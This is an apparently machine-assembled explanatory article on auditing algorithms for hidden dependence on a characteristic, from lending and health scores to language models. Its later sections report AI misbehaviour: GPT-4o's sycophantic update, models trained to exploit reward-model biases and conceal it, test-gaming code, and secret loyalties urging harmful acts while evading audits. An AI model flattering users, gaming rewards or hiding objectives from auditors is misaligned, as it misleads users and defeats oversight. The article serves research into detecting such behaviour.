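An outside reviewer, paid by Meta, checks compliance using totals that Meta supplies. The reviewer does not run test ads and receives no information about costs, so it would not have found the 12% increase. According to the Justice Department, court oversight of the settlement was due to run until 27 June 2026.

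Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, splitting a budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of their comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did for the same money. The remedy also uses gender and race more openly than any other method here.

Corpus and Koenecke adapted this idea for a state agency that used Google ads to promote help for small businesses. The ads had gone disproportionately to people Google classed as men. Targeting men and women separately would have corrected this but excluded everyone whose gender Google could not infer. A split that included those people reduced the skew at a lower cost than targeting by gender alone. Anyone making a correction that relies on measuring X has to decide how to treat people whose X is unknown.

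### A health score that predicted cost

Removing information from the inputs is the wrong remedy when X affects the outcome that a system predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

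The researchers compared the scores with patients' medical records at a large teaching hospital. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The score predicted cost reasonably well for both groups, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so their lower predicted costs made them appear healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically referred patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

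The researchers then trained new models on the same data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This shows that the choice of target caused much of the disparity. Most audits of deployed systems cannot reach such a causal conclusion, but the researchers had the inputs and outcomes they needed to train alternative models.

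It does not show why spending differed. Poorer access to care and unequal treatment by doctors could both contribute. The new target is also a proxy, since a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients' illnesses are more likely to go undiagnosed, a model that predicts recorded conditions will still underestimate their needs.

### How lenders look for proxies

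US lenders have to decide which variables are too close to a protected characteristic to use. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) summarises interviews by Black and colleagues about how lenders make this decision. Lenders typically combine human judgement with informal statistical checks, and many sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. They have no agreed threshold for when a variable counts as a proxy. Credit scores, for example, are widely accepted even though they differ between demographic groups.

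Sharma proposes a more systematic test. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs a lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research, has a commercial interest in the method and has applied for patents on parts of it. Sharma does not disclose whether Upstart or its partners use the method.

The test looks for the single value, or range of values, of a variable that most strongly indicates membership of a protected group. Let π be the group's share of all applicants, and let B be how many times more common a value must be among members than among non-members to count as a proxy. The test flags the variable if, among applicants with some value, the group's share is at least

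$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

With B = 19, the threshold is 83% for a group that makes up 20% of applicants and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for the smaller group, because a value would have to be about 614 times as common among its members as among other applicants.

Checking individual values can catch proxies that an average would hide. In one of Sharma's synthetic examples, 1% of people had a certain value, and about 85% of those people belonged to the protected group. The correlation between the variable and group membership was only 0.18, so a lender that screened by correlation might have allowed the variable.

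But the test examines one variable at a time. In the earlier example of a lender that deleted nationality, each clue was right for 80% of applicants, so it was four times as common in one group as in the other, well below a limit of 19. Nine such clues would all pass, although together they nearly always reveal nationality. Sharma acknowledges this problem and relies on separate checks for unequal outcomes. In the United States, the 2026 amendment to Regulation B removed one of the legal reasons for lenders to run those checks.

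Lenders often do not know applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Sharma notes that the test's correction for errors in these estimates fails when the variable being tested was used to make them. The correction therefore fails for postcodes, which are among the most obvious variables to check.

For variables that fail the test, the paper proposes an adjustment that makes their most revealing values less informative about the group. In US census data, the test flagged education as a proxy for a small racial category. One version of the adjustment kept 51% to 89% of the accuracy that education had added to an income prediction, depending on how strongly it altered the variable. But education failed only because B was set to 3. It would have passed easily with B at 19, the value used in the synthetic examples.

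All these results come from synthetic or public data. They show that the test can find some proxies that simpler measures miss, but not whether it would make a working lender's decisions depend less on race. Finding out would require access to a lender's model and applications.

### The update that made ChatGPT flattering

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, such as flattering users and telling them what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

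The update combined several changes, including better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

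An invented example shows how a small change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering reply 1 point less than an honest one, while users' ratings give it 3 points more. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, flattery loses by

$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 3 = -0.6.$$

If the main signal's weight falls to 70%, flattery scores 0.2 points higher overall, so training favours it even though the main signal still penalises it as much as before.

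OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

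The user trial was poorly suited to finding this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to the reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training will increase flattery and the trial's ratings will improve. A useful check needed to measure sycophancy another way, as the testers did informally.

Within two days of the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, then restored the previous version of the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training and prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the later account, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and that concerns about behaviour could block a release even when the numbers looked good.

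This is unusually direct evidence, because OpenAI knew what it had changed in training. But it calls its explanation an early assessment, and says only that the changes "may have played a part". It does not report retraining the model without the new reward, which would show how much of the flattery that reward had caused. The account is consistent with the experiments on reward models that favour agreeable answers, but it cannot separate the effect of users' ratings from the effect of the other changes.

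## What passing an invariance test does and does not imply

OpenAI's required checks on GPT-4o missed its flattery because none of them measured it. When a test does measure the right thing, what a pass implies depends on what the test changed, which inputs it covered and whether the system could have a fault that the test would not reveal.

Invariance tests check whether a system behaves the same when X, or the domain, changes. In a swap test, an auditor changes only X in an input and compares the two outputs, for example by submitting the same loan application with two different nationalities. In a group comparison, the auditor leaves the inputs as they are and compares approval rates or error rates between people with different values of X. In a domain comparison, the auditor runs the system in several settings, such as different countries or years, and checks whether its behaviour changes.

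| Test | Claim that a failure refutes | Claim that a pass cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Swap X | Changing X alone never changes the output | Nothing else in the input stands in for X |
| Compare groups | Outputs are statistically independent of X | No individual decision depends on X |
| Compare domains | Behaviour is the same in every domain | Behaviour will be the same in a domain nobody tested |

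Failing an invariance test can be conclusive. If two applications differ only in nationality and a lender accepts one and rejects the other, nationality can affect its decisions, however the model works inside. The main complication is that some systems, including most language models, vary their answers at random, so the auditor also has to submit pairs of identical applications. If 3% of identical pairs get different decisions, finding different decisions in 3% of the pairs that differ only in nationality is no evidence that nationality matters.

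The swap test shows whether the recommender uses readers' opinions, which its designer allows, but not whether it changes them. In this test, an auditor changes a reader's recorded opinions and compares the recommendations. To test whether the recommender changes what readers believe, the auditor has to vary the recommendations instead. One way is to randomly assign some readers to the recommender and others to an editor's selection, and later compare the two groups' beliefs.

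### A lender that looks only at postcodes

Suppose a lender approves everyone who lives in postcode 1 and nobody else. In its city, 80% of people of nationality A and 20% of people of nationality B live there, so the lender approves 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. An auditor who swaps the nationality on every application will still find that no decision changes, because the lender's rule doesn't use nationality.

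These results are consistent. The swap test changes an applicant's nationality but not her address, so it cannot detect any effect of what the address reveals about nationality.

A lender can also pass the group comparison and fail the swap test. Suppose the two groups have the same income distribution, and a lender approves the higher-earning half of group A and the lower-earning half of group B. It approves 50% of each group, but swapping the nationality on any application reverses the decision.

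Suppose the postcode lender opens a branch in a second city, where half of each group lives in postcode 1. It approves 50% of each group there, so an auditor who looked only at that city would find no gap between the groups. Comparing the two cities would show the gap falling from 60 percentage points to zero, although the lender's rule was the same in both. A change between domains can therefore come from the people, the system or both.

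### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 applications independently from some pool, swaps the nationality on each, and finds that no decision changes. If p is the share of applications in the pool whose decision would change, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. It equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A lender whose decisions depended on nationality in one case in 100 would have had about a one in 12 trillion chance of passing. But a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

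The calculation also requires independent trials. If the auditor wrote only 30 applications and submitted each one 100 times, the repeats would mostly give the same answer. The test might then provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would give a bound of about 10%.

The bound also applies only to the pool that the auditor sampled. Suppose the lender uses nationality only for self-employed applicants with income from abroad, who make up one in 10,000 of the test pool. A sample of 3,000 draws has a 74% chance of including none of them. If they make up 5% of real applicants, a million real applications will contain 50,000 failures.

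Auditors can sometimes get a tighter bound from fewer trials by choosing their queries carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. The method measures the gap between two groups in how reliably the system ranks positive cases above negative ones, such as hateful comments above harmless ones. It trains two small models to match every score the system has given so far, while making the gap as large as possible in one model and as small as possible in the other. The auditor then queries the cases on which the two models disagree most, which narrows the range of plausible gaps.

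On a deliberately biased hate-speech classifier, the method needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced by group and label needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1-mini estimated people's professions from their biographies, the method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748. However, the auditor needs a pool of cases with known groups and correct answers, and the method estimates the gap in that pool. The true gap may also lie outside the range if the small models can't imitate the system.

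### When the audit uses the wrong population

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) proves that an audit's error can grow in proportion to the distance between the population it uses and the real one. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any set of inputs. For a distance α, the paper constructs a system and two populations for which the measured gap between groups is wrong by exactly α.

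Their construction can be illustrated with a lender. Online applicants have a 50% chance of approval whatever their nationality. Among people who apply through a phone app, the lender approves everyone of nationality A and nobody of nationality B. An auditor whose test pool contains only online applications finds no gap. If 10% of each group uses the app, the distance between the test pool and the real applicants is 0.1. The true approval rates are 55% and 45%, so the auditor has missed a gap of 10 percentage points. In the original proof the two populations are swapped, and the audit finds a gap that real users don't experience.

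The theorem shows that such a case exists. It doesn't show that every mismatch causes an error, or limit how large the error can be. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, and everyone in group B uses the app while nobody in group A does, the distance is only 0.05. But the lender approves half of group A and nobody from group B, so the audit misses a gap of 50 percentage points.

To see how much this matters with real data, the researchers trained a model on census records from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The share of people it predicted to be high earners differed by only 0.01 between men and women in California. When they audited the same model with records from other states, their estimates of the California gap were wrong by about 0.13 on average. An auditor using data from any of six states, including Utah and Nebraska, would have reached the wrong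 conclusion about whether the model met a common fairness threshold.

They propose that the company run its model on its own data and release a privacy-protected version of the results. That deals with the mismatch, but the auditor then has to trust that the company used a representative sample and the model it actually deploys.

### What invariance implies for ordinary data

A more demanding test than swapping the label would change the applicant's nationality along with everything that nationality affects. Let W(a) be the application a person would have submitted if her nationality had been a. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to X if, for all values a and b,

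$$f(W(a)) = f(W(b)).$$

If nationality affects where people live, the postcode lender fails this test. But nobody can run the test directly, because each person submits only one of the two applications. Veitch and colleagues therefore ask what a counterfactually invariant predictor would look like in data that an auditor can collect, and the answer depends on the causal process that generated the data.

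One possibility is that the input causes the outcome. For example, an applicant's finances affect whether she repays, and the text of a product review affects how many readers vote it helpful. If X and the outcome are also associated because something else influences both, an invariant predictor's outputs must be independent of X. For the lender, this means approving applicants of all nationalities at the same rate.

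The association might instead come from how the data were selected. A bank's records may cover only the loans its officers granted, and the officers may have demanded better repayment prospects from applicants of one nationality. If X has no legitimate connection with the outcome, an invariant predictor's outputs must then be independent of X among people with the same outcome. For the bank, this means approving the same share of each nationality among those who would repay, and the same share among those who would default.

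The same condition applies when the outcome causes the input, as when a critic's opinion of a film determines what she writes. If a predictor of star ratings is invariant to genre, its predictions must have the same distribution for comedies and romances with the same true rating.

These conditions usually conflict. Suppose 90% of applicants from group A and 70% from group B would repay, and a lender approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in each group. The lender meets the condition for selected data, but it approves 83% of group A and 69% of group B, so it fails the condition for a common cause. An auditor has to know where the association came from to tell whether that failure counts against the lender. If the records reflect both a common cause and selection, which is plausible for a bank, the theorem gives neither condition for predictions from causes.

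Meeting the right condition is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. The lender that approved the higher-earning half of one group and the lower-earning half of the other had equal approval rates, but changing any applicant's nationality would have reversed the decision. A model can also pass the test because the data contain no applicants of a nationality it would treat differently.

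A system can also fail the condition and still be counterfactually invariant, because the theorem assumes that the parts of the input unaffected by X are also statistically independent of X. Suppose applicants of one nationality are younger on average, but their nationality does not cause the age difference. A lender that considers only age could then be counterfactually invariant and still have unequal approval rates.

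Veitch and colleagues tested whether enforcing these conditions during training helps. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, with a penalty on differences between its prediction distributions for different values of X. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in reviews so that they carried information about X, then switched the alteration to see whether the predicted rating changed. With the penalty that matched how the data arose, 1.4% of predictions changed. With the mismatched penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and reaching it greatly reduced accuracy. In another test, they swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews, and a mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to the swap.

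They also prove that, under certain conditions on how the data arose, the most accurate invariant predictor in the training domain is also the most accurate invariant predictor in a new domain. The new domain must also have the same causal relationships and the same overall frequency of each outcome, and differ only in the unwanted association between X and the outcome. This conclusion is much broader than an auditor could draw from a few thousand clean trials, but it relies on causal assumptions that those trials cannot test.

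The experiments agreed with the theory. An ordinary model trained to predict whether readers would find a review helpful relied on the association between helpfulness and the review's sentiment. It did worse than guessing when the researchers reversed that association strongly enough. Models trained with the matching penalty did better under this reversal, though they were somewhat less accurate in the original domain.

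### Holding income fixed

A lender accused of unequal approval rates may reply that its decisions depend on income, and that nationality makes no difference among people with the same income. This is a claim of conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, without further assumptions, no useful statistical test of such a claim exists when the variable held fixed is continuous.

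A test is valid at the 5% level if it raises an alarm at most 5% of the time when the claim is true. Its power is the probability that it raises an alarm when the claim is false. Shah and Peters show that a test valid at the 5% level for every continuous distribution has at most 5% power against every alternative. Such a test would do no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random one time in 20, however blatantly the lender discriminated and however many applications the auditor collected.

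The proof compares two worlds with almost identical data. In the first, a lender favours one nationality among people with equal incomes. In the second, the distant decimal places of each person's income encode their nationality. Anyone who knows the exact income then also knows the nationality, so nationality adds no information about the decision and the lender's claim is true. But the incomes differ so little between the worlds that a test would raise an alarm about equally often in both. A valid test must rarely raise an alarm in the second world, so it will also rarely raise one in the first.

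The auditor could avoid this problem by sorting incomes into a few bands, because the theorem doesn't apply to a variable with a small number of values. However, the test would then compare applicants in the same band rather than applicants with the same income. Within a band from €30,000 to €40,000, applicants from group A might earn more on average, so their approval rate could be higher even if the lender considered only exact income.

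Comparing overall approval rates avoids this difficulty. The auditor can shuffle the nationalities among the applicants many times and count how often the shuffled data show a gap at least as large as the real one. This test is valid without assumptions about how incomes or approvals vary.

To test the claim with exact incomes, Shah and Peters propose predicting both nationality and approval from income, then checking whether the prediction errors go together. Code nationality as x, approval as y and income as z, and let f̂ and ĝ be the two predictions. For each of n applicants, multiply the errors:

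$$R_i = \big(x_i - \hat f(z_i)\big)\big(y_i - \hat g(z_i)\big), \qquad T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}.$$

If nationality makes no difference once income is fixed, the products average about zero and T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The auditor can raise an alarm when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The normal approximation requires predictions accurate enough for the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. The auditor therefore has to assume something about how smoothly approval and nationality vary with income, which is a more familiar problem than modelling all the data at once.

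Even then, a pass doesn't prove the claim. If the lender favours group A among high earners and group B to the same extent among low earners, the products can cancel out, leaving T near zero.

Shah and Peters also note that conditional independence is testable if the distribution of X given the other variables is known. An auditor who writes the applications and assigns each nationality by tossing a coin knows that distribution exactly. Swap tests have this advantage over records of real applicants, though they test only the nationality label.

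### Training on several domains

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) also turns the domain comparison into a training method. Its example is a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. If 80% of cows are on grass in one country and 90% in another, the strength of the link between background and species differs between the countries, while the link between shape and species stays the same. Pooling the pictures would hide this difference, so the method keeps each country's pictures separate.

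It looks for a representation Φ of the input on which a single classifier w is the best possible in every training domain e:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e,$$

where R_e is the average loss in domain e. A representation that includes the background should fail this requirement, because the best weight for the background differs between countries.

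In the main demonstration, models had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. The researchers made 25% of the labels wrong and coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so it predicted the label better than the digit did. In the test domain it matched only 10% of the time. An ordinary model was right 87.4% of the time in training and 17.1% in the test. A model trained with invariant risk minimisation was right 70.8% of the time in training and 66.9% in the test, not far below the 75% that a model would get by reading every digit correctly.

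That success depended on having enough domains for the number of misleading features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) find the exact condition in a model where the inputs are linear combinations of two kinds of normally distributed features. The outcome's relation to the invariant features is the same in every domain, while its relation to the varying features differs between domains. If the number of training domains, E, is greater than the number of dimensions of the varying features, d, then invariant risk minimization removes all the varying features, apart from degenerate cases. If E is at most d, and the domains' average values for the varying features are linearly independent, the method's best solution keeps some of them, even with unlimited data from each domain.

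For example, suppose a lender has two clues to nationality, one from employers and one from addresses, each with noise of variance 1. The table shows each clue's average among people who repay. Among those who default, the averages have the opposite sign.

| Country | Employer clue | Address clue | Sum of the clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Third | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

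Each clue relates to repayment differently in the first two countries, but the sum of the clues relates to it in the same way in both. If the lender trains on only these two countries, the method therefore treats the sum as invariant and uses it because it improves accuracy. In the third country, the sum predicts repayment in the wrong direction. Training on all three countries would have prevented this error, because no combination of the two clues has the same relation to repayment in all three.

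The coloured digits met this condition, with one misleading feature and two training domains. In more complex data, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the misleading features to far outnumber the available domains. For example, a lender that trained on all 27 countries of the European Union could remove 26 dimensions of varying features, but if the data had 40 such dimensions, the best solution would still use 14.

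In the practical version of the method, Arjovsky and colleagues made the calculation manageable by replacing the full requirement with a penalty that only checks whether rescaling the predictions would improve them in any training domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves that this weaker requirement can leave X in the predictor even with infinitely many training domains.

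### Different rules behind the same decisions

Their example also shows how little a set of identical decisions can reveal. It has two yes-or-no signals, which in the lender's case could be income and employer. The income signal is right 90% of the time everywhere. The employer signal is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. Each method gives applicants a score between −1 and 1, and the lender approves those above zero:

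| Training method | Score if both signals are good | Score if only income is good | Loss in training domains | Loss in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance requirement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical version | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.38 |

All three models approve the same people. Two of them use the employer signal, but a swap test that changed the signal and compared decisions would show no difference in any of the models. An auditor who could see the scores would immediately notice the signal's effect. Applicants would notice too if the lender raised its threshold to 0.5, because those two models would then reject people with a good income and the wrong employer.

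More testing in familiar conditions may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear predictor that uses only invariant features near the training domains and all the features elsewhere. When the varying features have 1,000 dimensions, one version differs from the truly invariant predictor on fewer than one training case in 30 trillion. In a distant domain, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinary predictor, and if the misleading correlations reverse strongly enough there, it is nearly always wrong. The theorem doesn't show that training would produce this predictor, but it does show that a system can match an invariant predictor almost perfectly on the training domains and still behave differently elsewhere.

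Similarly, a system's behaviour on a finite set of tests does not determine its objective. Suppose U(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and an auditor tests a finite set of situations. Let g(s, a) be any quantity that is zero in all of those situations. A system that maximises U + g can then pass every test that a system maximising U passes, whatever values g takes elsewhere.

The recommender with two articles about a tram line is a less artificial example. Suppose a trial shows each reader one article and sends no follow-up, and the recommender can take this into account. A recommender that maximises total clicks and one with a path-specific objective then both show the balanced article, which more readers click on. Once the site starts sending follow-ups, the first recommender switches to the alarmist article because hardened opinions now lead to more clicks, while the second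 keeps showing the balanced one. Adding follow-ups to the trial would therefore have distinguished the two recommenders, which no number of repetitions of the original trial could do.

An auditor can design such a change only after thinking of the objective it is meant to expose. Access to training makes this easier. Someone who knows the reward can look for ways that influencing X would increase it, then retrain the system without that advantage and see whether its behaviour changes. Knowing the training data also helps, as it did in the loan experiment, where the researchers had reason to suspect from the scores alone that the system was using nationality, before they swapped the labels. An auditor of a deployed system seldom has an independent record of its objective to check such an inference against, so some researchers practise on models whose objectives they have planted themselves.

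## Audits of models whose hidden objective is known to the experimenters

When researchers plant an objective in a model, they can measure how well an audit finds it, because they already know the answer. One team trains the model to pursue the objective, and a second team, which doesn't know the objective, tries to find it. Researchers call this exercise an auditing game and the trained model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study as stand-ins for other species.

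### A model trained to exploit reward models

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, so X was the approval of whatever scores its answers. The model first read documents describing 52 invented biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it makes no sense. Further training taught it to act on these biases and to hide that it did. Hiding this was consistent with the objective, because one of the biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that training flaws might affect a model's behaviour.

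An auditor might notice the chocolate without seeing what it has in common with the model's unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations. The auditor had to find the objective behind all three behaviours to win.

Experiments can test whether the model exploited different biases for a common aim. The researchers held some biases back, training the model on descriptions of them but not on exploiting them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test on a version of the model rebuilt from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers also made the rebuilt model exploit the five held-out biases more often. Training it only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well. This is decent evidence that the rebuilt model had learned something broader than a list of habits.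 But its training data described the held-out biases, so the test doesn't show that it would look for biases it had no description of.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the original model and three found its objective. One successful method used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Auditors can look at which texts activate each feature. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes in its summary of the study that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

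Less direct prompts occasionally worked on the original model. It revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples when the researchers made it write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when they made it continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour. Both techniques almost always failed on the rebuilt model after it was trained not to confess, so the same audit can give different results even on a close copy of a model.

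The replication also found that one feature of an existing sparse autoencoder activated where the rebuilt model exploited a bias. The same feature responded to chemistry terms in ordinary text. The researchers did not run a new auditing game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have noticed or understood the feature.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after training. In a model with these planted biases, the method picked out "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases. It also picked out "AI", which points to their common theme. The method needs a copy of the model from before the training, which an outside auditor rarely has. "Chocolate" is also a more obvious clue to someone who has already seen the list of biases.

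### AI agents as auditors

A human team can audit each model only once, because afterwards it knows the hidden objective. An AI agent can start afresh every time, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools and compare the results.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with the Marks model, search its training data and inspect its internal features. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often stuck to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, and the success rate rose to 42%.

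Pooling reports from ten independent agents, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce at least one correct report 75% of the time, but someone who didn't know the answer would still have to work out which report was right. Anthropic also warns that it developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the figures may be unrepresentative.

AuditBench repeats the exercise with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and scepticism about AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

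With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It reliably found flattery, which shows up in normal replies, but rarely found a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The most useful extra tool raised the overall success rate to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. When a similar tool had the audited models write users' messages, those that favoured Anthropic's researchers tended to invent users from Anthropic, and the agent followed up this clue.

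Success rates differed widely between training methods. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A tool could also reveal the right evidence without helping the agent. One model wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. Its internal features pointed to the formats used in programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. When another tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these false confessions.

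All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. An agent allowed ten guesses also has little reason to avoid wrong ones. The auditor of a real lender has to decide whether there is anything to find, and a false accusation does harm.

### Planted biases about patients

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases that resemble the lender's. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or recommending low doses for Asian patients. They kept the models that often gave the biased answer when the vignette mentioned the relevant characteristic and seldom did when it didn't. A swap test on the right characteristic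 would therefore expose the bias in any of these models.

The auditor, another language model, was not told which characteristic to swap. It received ten biased answers and could then query the model. Over three audits of each of 163 models, it identified the racial bias best and the age bias worst.

The auditor's success using questions alone correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the models mentioned the patient's characteristic when explaining a biased answer. The researchers had trained the models to choose biased answers, but not on examples of biased reasoning, so any explanation came from habits the models already had. An auditor that relies on explanations would do badly with the lender that conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries.

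### Knowing whom to ask about

Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor needs to know in advance. Their models, in three sizes, have a hidden loyalty to one politician. The models encourage users to take harmful actions on the politician's behalf in particular circumstances and behave normally otherwise. They showed this loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met those circumstances.

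The auditors used five questioning techniques and could see only the models' outputs. The table gives the share of responses that revealed the loyalty, after the researchers removed false positives by hand. Each share is based on 150 responses, and model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 | 7 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
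| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The circumstances, but not the person | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The person, but not the circumstances | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The trained models scored zero, like untrained ones, until the auditors knew the politician's name. Knowing only the circumstances didn't help. Part of the rise once the auditors had the name may come from the scoring, because a response counted only if it identified the politician, and auditors who knew the name could put it in their questions. But untrained models still scored zero when given the same name, so the name alone doesn't explain the rise.

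The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations. When given full knowledge, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations with each trained model. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the trained version. Extreme prompts can elicit such replies from a model with no loyalty, so the auditor's results for a trained model need to be compared with those for an untrained one.

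Auditors can test for a suspected loyalty by changing which politician their questions name. When the questions put to the 7-billion-parameter model named its real favourite, 18% of responses revealed a loyalty, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. This comparison can confirm a suspicion, but it is an inefficient way to search for an unknown favourite. Testing 200 people in 50 kinds of circumstance, with 20 conversations each, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger accept that such a search is impractical unless the auditor can first narrow the list.

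The lender's auditor has a milder form of the same problem. Swapping nationalities is easy because the law or the designer has already named nationality as X. An auditor who knew only that the lender might be unfair to somebody would have to guess which characteristic to change.

### Noise in comparisons between domains

Auditors often use an automated detector to judge a model's answers, then compare the detector's verdicts across domains. If the verdicts differ, the domain may have changed the model's behaviour or the detector's accuracy, or the detector may be inconsistent.

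*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) measured that inconsistency in detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The researchers altered nearly 15,000 pieces of reasoning in ways that should leave the verdict unchanged, such as paraphrasing or translating them, and compared the results with repeat runs that changed only the random seed. Over 80% of the changes in verdict came from this random variation. The researchers had predicted that the alterations themselves would change more than 25% of verdicts, but the figure was 5% for one existing detector and 7% for their own.

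Before comparing a detector's verdicts on two countries' loan applications, an auditor should rerun the detector on one country's applications to see how much its verdicts vary when the applications stay the same. A swap test needs pairs of identical applications for the same reason.

The domain did affect accuracy, however. On a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every existing detector lost at least 0.15 under new conditions, and one fell from 0.77 to 0.48 in a new language. The two findings are compatible, because averaging several runs removes random variation but doesn't correct a detector that is consistently wrong in the new domain. These detectors weren't used to look for hidden objectives, so the 80% figure may not apply to audits for hidden objectives, but the rerun is worth doing in any such audit.

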